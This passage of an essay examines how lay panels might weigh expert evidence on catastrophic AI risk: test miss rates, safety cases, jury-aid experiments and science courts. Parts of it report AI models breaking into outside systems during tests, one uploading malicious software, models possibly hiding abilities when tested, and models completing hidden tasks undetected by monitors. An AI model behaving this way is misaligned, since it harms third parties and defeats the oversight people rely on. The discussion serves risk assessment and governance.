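|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the bottom row, models with the ability pass exactly as often as models without it, so the result is worthless.

A second test helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If two tests each independently miss 30% of dangerous models, passing both lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1.2%. If a model can hide its ability from both in the same way, the chance stays at 3.6%, where the first pass left it. A developer's list of a dozen passed tests may therefore contain as little as one piece of evidence.

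False-negative rates are hard to measure because nobody knows how many dangers a test has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an unusual case in which the company discovered one of its own misses. In 2026, it searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. It later discovered that the search had overlooked some transcripts, and these contained a fourth. The first search had therefore missed one of the four known incidents, but four incidents are far too few to give a rate.

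Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about the kinds of incidents its software could recognize, but it reveals little about other kinds.

### Tests that mislead in both directions

A test can make a model look safer than it is if the testers don't try hard enough to bring out its abilities. In one benchmark in the system card, models try to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, and are scored on how many of 16 steps they achieve. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 steps on its own and 12.61 when the testing software told it to keep going each time it stopped early. Such a reminder takes little effort, and real attackers could spend months finding better methods. By comparison, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access for its own tests of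 Mythos 5.1's research abilities.

The model may also recognize that it is being tested, and behave better than it otherwise would or hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this may be more common than the company believes.

Recognizing a test could also make a model behave worse. In the four break-ins, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload malicious software to a public repository, and repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. If it attacked only because it thought nothing was real, the incident exaggerates how dangerous it would be in ordinary use. Anthropic is not convinced, because the model had clear evidence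 that the internet was real and still took offensive actions when researchers edited the transcript to make this more obvious.

Results also depend on the test conditions. One evaluation measures how often a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitoring system detecting it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 13.9% with it on. A customer with a weaker monitor would presumably see a higher rate than either.

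Tests can also become too easy for good models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August report expressed less confidence about an unreleased model because the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once every new model gets nearly full marks, the scores can't distinguish a more dangerous model from its predecessor. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version ten weeks after the card for 5.1 appeared.

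Other features of tests make models look more dangerous than they are. The Firefox test left out the browser's process sandbox, a barrier a real attacker would also have to get past, so the model's 98% success rate does not apply to an ordinary browser. In another exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it. But all five teams had the model, so there was no control group to check that claim against.

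A single test can both overstate and understate what a model can do. For example, one test asks models to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic warns that the automatic marking may pass designs that would never produce a working virus and reject some approaches that could succeed. The company plans to drop the test.

Opposing experts could spend a whole hearing listing flaws like these. A panel will learn more if the experts also have to say whether each flaw raises or lowers the result, and by roughly how much.

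### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even if every test is sound, the reasoning that leads from the tests to a probability may not be. The point made by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. Suppose the developer's expert argues that a model carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. A panellist thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1% if it did. The risk is then

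(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.000101, or about one in 10,000.

The panellist's answer is 100 times the probability the expert claimed, almost entirely because the expert's argument might be flawed. If the expert refined the calculation and got one in a billion, the panellist's answer would barely change, but having someone else check the argument could change it a great deal.

Recent experience suggests that assuming a 1% chance of a serious flaw is not too suspicious. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for 11 months and that the company downgraded its February risk verdict. In a report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thought the errors posed no significant risk with that model but showed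 a standard of rigor that would be too low for more capable ones.

Outside reviewers have found problems with the reasoning too. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. An unsupported conclusion can still be true, and none of these problems is known to have led to a catastrophe. They don't show how often such arguments are seriously flawed, but they make 99% confidence in a new one seem high.

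The panel in the invented hearing can work backward from the 2% threshold. Suppose its members think the risk is about 20%, the pessimist's figure, if the developer's argument fails, and negligible if it holds. The risk then reaches the threshold when the chance of a serious flaw is 10%, because 0.10 × 20% = 2%. So the panel has to decide whether it is at least 90% sure of the argument. That is still a hard question, but lay people can discuss it by asking who checked the argument, what they had access to and what they found.

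This way of thinking can be abused, because anyone can imagine a flaw in any argument and then justify refusing anything by assuming a high enough risk if the argument is flawed. Panellists should therefore have reasons for both the chance they give that the argument is flawed and the risk they assume if it is. A sensible starting point for that risk is what they would have estimated if they had never heard the argument.

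### Do safety cases help?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. A typical one starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. Some also include rebuttals, which are reasons a claim might be false, and answers to them.

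AI developers have begun to write similar documents. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. They published it with an internal review and a review by METR. The August 2026 report divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight unnoticed. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because a lack of observed bad behaviour is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden it.

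This layout would help a panel find the point that matters. The system card for Mythos 5.1 included an update to the first claim. The new model did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview on the hidden-task evaluation, but Anthropic thought the claim was not significantly weaker, partly because it had also improved its monitoring system. A lay panel can follow that argument, and could ask an outside expert whether the monitor had improved as much as the model.

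The layout should also show whether the argument needs every claim to be true or only one of them. Anthropic gives four separate arguments for its claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. If each independently had a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all four were misleading would be 0.2^4, or 0.16%. If one hidden fact about the model could make all four misleading at once, the chance could be as high as 20%. A diagram with four boxes pointing to one conclusion makes the argument look equally strong in both cases.

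Rebuttals may help lay people more than tidy claims do, just as a lawyer's explanation of the weaker study helped mock jurors in Salerno and colleagues' research. But the developer usually writes the safety case and so chooses which objections to include. Answering a weak objection confidently could make a bad argument look as if it had survived a serious challenge, so the objections will be more useful if they come from someone who believes them.

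Safety cases can mislead specialists too. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

An outside review offers some protection, but the panel needs to know how thorough it was. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their METR review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions.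 They expect the terms of future reviews to be different. A panel told only that the report had been "independently reviewed" would probably assume the check was more thorough than it was.

### A one-page summary for the invented hearing

The left-hand column below is a page the panel could read before the experts speak. Its test results are invented. The right-hand column is for the organizer and shows the support for each element. "Experiments" means researchers have tested something close to it on lay people, though not in a hearing about AI catastrophe. "Borrowed" means it comes from practice or indirect findings in another field. "Untested" means no experiment discussed so far bears on it directly.

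| What the panel reads | Support |
|---|---|
| Should the developer be allowed to release this model for the next five years? Write down how likely you think a catastrophe is. Then write down the highest chance you would accept. | Borrowed from commitment hearings, where jurors seemed to mix up the two |
| A catastrophe is one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. It could be far worse, up to human extinction. | Untested, with figures from state law |
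| Three experts put the chance over five years at 1, 100 and 2,000 in 10,000. On the middle estimate, 9,900 of 10,000 imagined releases end without a catastrophe. These are judgements, not counts. | Experiments for using numbers and for the effect of naming only one outcome; the last sentence is untested |
| With the model, 12 of 100 beginners wrote a workable plan for making a toxin. Without it, 4 of 100 did. | Experiments, in which mock jurors marked down a study without a control group |
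| The model passed a test for a dangerous biological ability. The test misses 30 in 100 models that have it. If you thought there was a 10% chance of the ability before, you should now think about 4%. This is not the chance of a catastrophe. | Untested |
| In 1,000 trials, the model never got around its safety checks. It could still do so up to 3 times in 1,000. | Borrowed from statistics |
| The testers had ten days, so the model may be more capable than they found. They also switched off its safeguards, so it may be less dangerous in use. | Untested |
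| An outside reviewer says the developer's argument fails if the model can hide its abilities. The developer says its monitors would notice. | Experiments, in which explaining the flaws in a study lowered trust in the weaker expert |
| The developer ran the tests, paid the reviewer and could have blocked the review. | Borrowed from trials, where jurors notice payment but can give it too much weight |
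| If you refuse, patients may wait longer for new treatments, and a rival may release a similar model anyway. | Untested |

The page doesn't label the risk low or high, because that is for the panel to decide. It includes the Bayesian calculation because most people revise their estimates too little when they weigh evidence on their own. But the 30% miss rate used in the calculation is probably the least certain number on the page, and printing it next to a precise answer could make both look more certain than they are. To show this uncertainty, the page might also give the answers for miss rates of 5% and 60%, though this would make it longer.

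Even the elements with experimental support might not work together. An organizer could try the page on volunteers, giving half of them a version in which the test misses 5 in 100 dangerous models and the other half a version in which it misses 60. Both versions would have to leave out the worked answer so that the organizer could check whether people use the miss rate themselves. If the two groups gave the same estimate of the chance that the model has the ability, printing the miss rate would have made no difference.

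## Which hearing procedures help a lay panel judge experts?

Even with a clear page of test results, panellists have to listen to experts who contradict one another. The organizer decides who testifies and in what order, whether panellists may ask questions, what training they get, and what they must answer at the end. Researchers have tried most of these options on mock jurors.

### A second expert

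American courts rely partly on opposing experts to expose weak science. In 2008 the psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera gave community members a written trial in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. Some participants also read testimony from an opposing expert. Hans reports that the opposing expert made people more sceptical of expert testimony generally, even when the defence expert's research was sound. Participants could tell sound research from flawed research, but the opposing expert didn't help them do it. Guilty verdicts were more common when there was an opposing expert, whether or not that expert discussed the defence expert's methods.

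In an AI hearing, distrust of everyone would help whichever side doesn't have the burden of proof.

Some rebuttals by opposing experts can help jurors judge scientific evidence. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera describes a later experiment in which jurors became more discerning after the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take them through a study's flaws and explain how those flaws undermined its conclusions. Well-informed cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group, but not an unreliable psychological test.

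*Battling to a draw* (Mitchell and Garrett, 2021) tested three rebuttals of fingerprint evidence on 1,716 adults. One expert explained how fingerprint examiners can go wrong in general, another said the print in this case was too poor to compare, and a third said it excluded the defendant. All three weakened the prosecution's evidence, but the two experts who had examined the print weakened it most. The effect also depended on whether jurors worried more about convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one. If this carries over to AI, an expert who has rerun the developer's test will influence a panel more than one who explains why tests fail in general. The experiment doesn't show whether jurors could have recognized an unfair rebuttal.

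### Experts appointed by the court

A judge can also appoint an expert who works for neither side. Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, added one to a mock car-accident trial in which each side already had a medical expert. Mock jurors agreed with the court's expert in every version except when that expert favoured a corporate defendant.

In an earlier experiment, however, Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) showed 686 registered voters a rape trial and found that they gave neutral experts no extra weight (*Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*). Jurors who deliberated also responded less to the content of testimony from a neutral expert than from one side's expert. Perhaps people listen less critically when nobody seems to be trying to persuade them.

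The two trials differed in many ways, so it is hard to say which result would hold for AI. Both give an organizer reason to worry, because jurors who side with the neutral expert by default, or who pay less attention to what that expert says, are not weighing the evidence. The exception in Cooper and Hall's experiment is also a concern. AI developers are corporations, so a panel might accept a neutral expert's warning about a model and disregard the same expert's reassurance.

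### Experts questioned together

In concurrent testimony, often called "hot-tubbing", the opposing experts meet before the trial and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. They then testify side by side about their disagreements and can question each other. Australian courts pioneered the method, and English civil courts adopted it as an option in 2013. Judges often like it. Peter McClellan, an Australian judge quoted by the Expert Institute, a company that supplies expert witnesses, said you could "feel the release of the tension". But judges in both countries nearly always use it in cases without a jury, so their experience is weak evidence of whether it helps lay people.

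Kovera's team ran experiments in the United States on having experts testify together, according to their project report on Grantome, a database of research grants. In one, jury-eligible people watched a one-hour robbery trial in which the defendant pleaded insanity. When the experts testified separately, jurors tended to follow the one with better credentials, however strong the evidence was, but credentials made no difference when the experts testified together. That is an advantage for testimony about AI, because credentials are a poor guide to who is right about it.

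Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) asked clinicians and advanced doctoral students to assess a defendant for the prosecution, the defence or the court. Prosecution experts thought him more responsible for his actions than defence experts did. The gap was 1.87 standard deviations, so a typical prosecution expert gave a higher rating than about 97% of the defence experts. Writing a joint report and testifying together didn't reduce the gap, but only 48 of the 93 participants got as far as testifying, so the study could have missed a modest change.

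The researchers had measured everyone's leanings beforehand. Among experts working for the court, those leanings did not affect the ratings, which suggests that working for a side brings out a bias that might otherwise stay hidden. Joint questioning could therefore help a panel on AI risk compare its witnesses, but it probably won't make the developer's scientist less biased toward the developer.

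Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, suggest the simpler change of scheduling opposing experts back to back. In an ordinary trial, jurors may wait days or weeks to hear the reply to a technical argument.

### Notes, questions, notebooks and checklists

The most thorough test of aids for jurors used a bank robbery trial with disputed mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005), 480 people called for jury duty in Delaware formed 60 juries of eight. They watched a video in which two experts agreed that hairs from the robber's sweatshirt matched the defendant, but disagreed about whether 6 or 57 other local men would also match.

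Ten juries had no aids. The other 50 had one or more of the aids in the table.

| Aid | Use | Effect on understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Taking notes | 88% took notes | None found |
| Sending questions to an expert | 22% asked one | None found |
| Notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary | 92% said it helped | Better on two factual tests than jurors without one |
| Checklist of questions about the DNA | 85% looked at it while deliberating | Better on one longer test than jurors without one |

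The last column overstates the benefit of the aids. In the most direct comparison, none of the groups with aids understood the evidence significantly better than the group with none. The gains appeared when the researchers pooled groups in other ways, and making more comparisons raises the chance that one looks good by luck. Jurors who used the checklist or notebook did better than those who ignored it, but they may just have been more diligent. Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004) call the results "a mixed picture" in their full report, *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*. The video was also only an hour long, so notes had little chance to be useful.

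Jurors' questions may be more useful in a longer hearing. Hans describes a study of 50 real civil trials in Arizona, where jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% were about credentials or experience, while a third were about what had caused the harm. An organizer can also use the questions to find out what jurors have misunderstood while there is still time to correct it.

The checklist is the easiest aid to copy. Its first question was whether the sweatshirt was probably the robber's, and jurors who answered "no" then read that the DNA could not help them identify him. An AI version could include a question about whether the model hid its ability during the test. A panellist who answered "very probably" would then read that a pass should hardly reassure her. But whoever writes the checklist decides which doubts it covers. In the DNA experiment, a quarter of the jurors thought contamination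 was likely although neither side had suggested it, and the checklist had no separate question about contamination.

### Short lessons

Training works better than the aids, at least on the subject it teaches. Hans and Saks describe an experiment in which Saks and N. J. Schweitzer used rules and worked examples to teach mock jurors the three requirements for showing causation: the cause comes before the effect, the two vary together, and nothing else explains the link. The jurors then watched a trial about a product and lung disease. Untrained jurors couldn't distinguish a well-designed study from a defective one, but trained jurors did better, and their verdicts reflected the difference.

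An Australian team gave mock jurors a 17-minute lesson on DNA, including five minutes on the probability of a chance match. The lesson clearly improved their understanding, and adding multimedia to the expert's talk brought no significant further gain. But when an epidemiologist explained to people from a jury pool how to read a two-by-two table of exposure and disease, they were no better at working out whether a chemical had caused the disease.

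LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues (2023), in *Improving juror assessments of forensic testimony and its effects*, tested a video about fingerprint examination on 641 adults. People who didn't see the video rated good and bad testimony about the same, while viewers rated the bad expert about half a standard deviation less credible and did not become suspicious of the good one. The video did not change verdicts, and special instructions after the trial had no effect. Together with jurors' poor grasp of ordinary instructions, this suggests that an organizer should teach panellists before they hear the evidence instead of warning them afterwards.

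Even a neutral lesson can draw complaints of bias. American courts have a video that explains patents to jurors. In a jury consultant's test, the share of mock jurors who knew that a court could cancel a patent rose from 24% to 63% after they watched it. Some lawyers accepted the script but complained that shots of conscientious patent examiners seemed to favour patent owners. A film about AI evaluations would face the same complaint if it showed careful engineers in a tidy laboratory.

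The form panellists fill in at the end also matters. Hans describes a trial about polluted groundwater in which jurors asked the judge what a question on the verdict form meant and got a confusing answer. They then answered the form inconsistently, and a court overturned the verdict. An organizer could reduce this risk by testing an AI panel's form on volunteers first.

### The science court

A more radical reform would have scientists rather than lay people judge disputed facts. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed this in 1967, and his idea became known as the science court. Advocates for each side of a technical dispute would list the factual claims they relied on. Their opponents would accept or challenge each claim, and the two sides would argue about the challenged ones before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the answer. The panel would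 publish its findings without making recommendations, and elected officials would then decide what to do.

A presidential task force proposed a trial run of a science court in 1976, but the government never held one. Minnesota's governor offered a science court to farmers and utilities fighting over a high-voltage power line, but they could not agree on the court's terms. People in such disputes often care about more than the facts the court would rule on. For example, a farmer who objects to losing land for a power line gains little from a ruling on its health effects.

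Critics also argued that scientists cannot settle the facts without making value judgements. For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI models have a dangerous ability, and that a test gives each model a score. The scientists must choose the score at which to call a model dangerous.

| Cut-off | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 270 |
| High | 30 | 90 |

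The low cut-off catches 25 more dangerous models than the higher one but also flags 180 more harmless ones, or 7.2 for each extra dangerous model caught. It is the better choice only if missing a dangerous model is more than 7.2 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. A scientist who chooses between the cut-offs is therefore making a value judgement, and a panel that hears only "the model is not dangerous" would not know this.

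The usual proposal, that scientists report probabilities instead of verdicts and let others set the cut-off, removes much of the problem. Some of it remains because someone still has to decide which harms to study and when the evidence is good enough to stop looking.

### Citizens set the limit and specialists estimate the risk

Recent proposals for AI divide the work along similar lines but give lay people a larger part. In 2026 one advocate of citizens' assemblies sorted AI governance into four tasks. In this scheme, assemblies are well suited to deciding what society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialized knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. In an emergency, officials should act within limits an assembly has already set.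 The invented hearing doesn't fit neatly into any one of these tasks, because its panel has to both set a tolerable risk and judge a technical dispute.

The Odyssean process, designed for catastrophic and other very complex risks, has three stages, each carried out by a different group. Specialists identify emerging problems and make structured estimates. Analysts then use computer models to look for policies that would work acceptably in many possible futures, rather than the best policy for one. About 100 randomly chosen citizens discuss their values and make the final choice.

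This could spare the panel from having to decide which expert is right. Suppose the developer could release its model only to vetted customers, which would reduce the benefit from $1 billion to $600 million and cut every expert's risk estimate to a twentieth. With a loss of $49 billion, the average results are:

| Whose estimate is right | Full release | Limited release |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist (0.01%) | Gain of $995 million | Gain of $600 million |
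| Middle expert (1%) | Gain of $500 million | Gain of $575 million |
| Pessimist (20%) | Loss of $9 billion | Gain of $104 million |

Limited release comes out ahead of refusal whichever expert is right. Of course, the experts might disagree about the "twentieth" as well.

Critics of the process point out that ordinary citizens can't check the models, so whoever runs them could control the result. Its designers reply that citizens should deliberate on their own before they see any specialist findings. Having several teams build competing models would also help. The designers can cite cases where parts of the process were used separately, such as in Dutch water planning, but apparently none where a decision went through the whole process.

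Others want lay people to have more authority than this. In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) argues that AI affects nearly everyone and that specialists left to themselves can overlook whole categories of harm, as those who governed the early internet failed to foresee misinformation and the loss of privacy. She also accepts that scientific truth doesn't depend on a vote and favours a mixture of lay and expert authority. Her main example, France's 2019 climate convention, shows how hard it is to keep the two roles apart. There, 150 citizens worked with experts to produce 149 proposals, and some citizens felt that the experts were steering them, particularly when the advice conflicted with their own priorities.

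### Trying the division on the invented hearing

If the residents set a limit of 2% and three specialists estimate the risk, the decision still depends on how the organizer combines their estimates. The organizer should therefore choose the method before anyone knows the estimates.

A single limit also doesn't distinguish between smaller and larger harms, so setting a separate limit for each level of harm would be safer.

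| Harm within five years | Residents' limit | Specialists' estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths | 2% | 1% | Passes |
| More than 10,000 deaths | 0.2% | 0.1% | Passes |
| More than 1 million deaths | 0.002% | 0.02% | Fails |

With only the first row, the panel would have approved the model.

Specialists and residents could also adjust their answers to get the result they want. For example, a specialist who favours release could estimate the risk at 1.9% after learning that the limit is 2%, and residents who dislike the developer could set the limit at 0.9% after learning that the estimate is 1%. Both groups should therefore submit their answers before seeing the other's. But people who choose a limit in the abstract may not stand by it when they see what it rules out, so the residents might be allowed one revision if they publish their reasons.

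The residents should also be able to reject an estimate. If the specialists can't answer a serious objection, such as that the model might have hidden its abilities, the residents could send the question to a second team. They shouldn't substitute their own number, because the work is divided to keep residents from making the estimates themselves.

### Who picks the experts?

All of these arrangements give power to whoever selects the experts. Hans and Saks describe a "gatekeeper effect", in which people rate scientific evidence more highly if they believe a judge has screened it. Panellists may assume that an organizer's experts are reliable because the organizer chose them.

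One procedure is blinding, which hides from experts which side is paying them. In *The effect of blinded experts on jurors' verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum studied a system in which an intermediary picks a qualified expert, who reviews the case without knowing which side asked. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* reports that in earlier research on a medical malpractice trial, mock jurors found blinded experts more credible and voted more often for the side that used them. In an AI hearing, experts might easily guess which side wanted the review. Many would also already have strong opinions about the developer, which blinding can't remove.

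Choosing experts by lottery stops anyone from picking favourites, but three experts are too few to represent minority views reliably. If one qualified expert in ten is a pessimist who puts the risk at 20%, a random group of three has a 73% chance of including no pessimists, and the panel would not hear their case. With 30 experts, that chance falls to about 4%. An organizer could therefore collect written estimates from 30 or more randomly chosen experts, then invite a few to explain the highest, lowest and middle answers.

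If a lottery picks the experts, someone still has to decide who is qualified to enter it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI specialists' median estimate of extinction risk from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', so a rule that admitted only one of these groups would largely determine the estimate the panel hears. The choice of AI tools to help the panel can also affect what it hears. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, thinks such tools could give citizens plain-language summaries and check facts during a hearing, but warns that their designers decide what counts as relevant information. An organizer could publish the entry rule and the choice of tools before drawing the lottery, so that the developer and its critics can object to both without knowing which experts will be picked.
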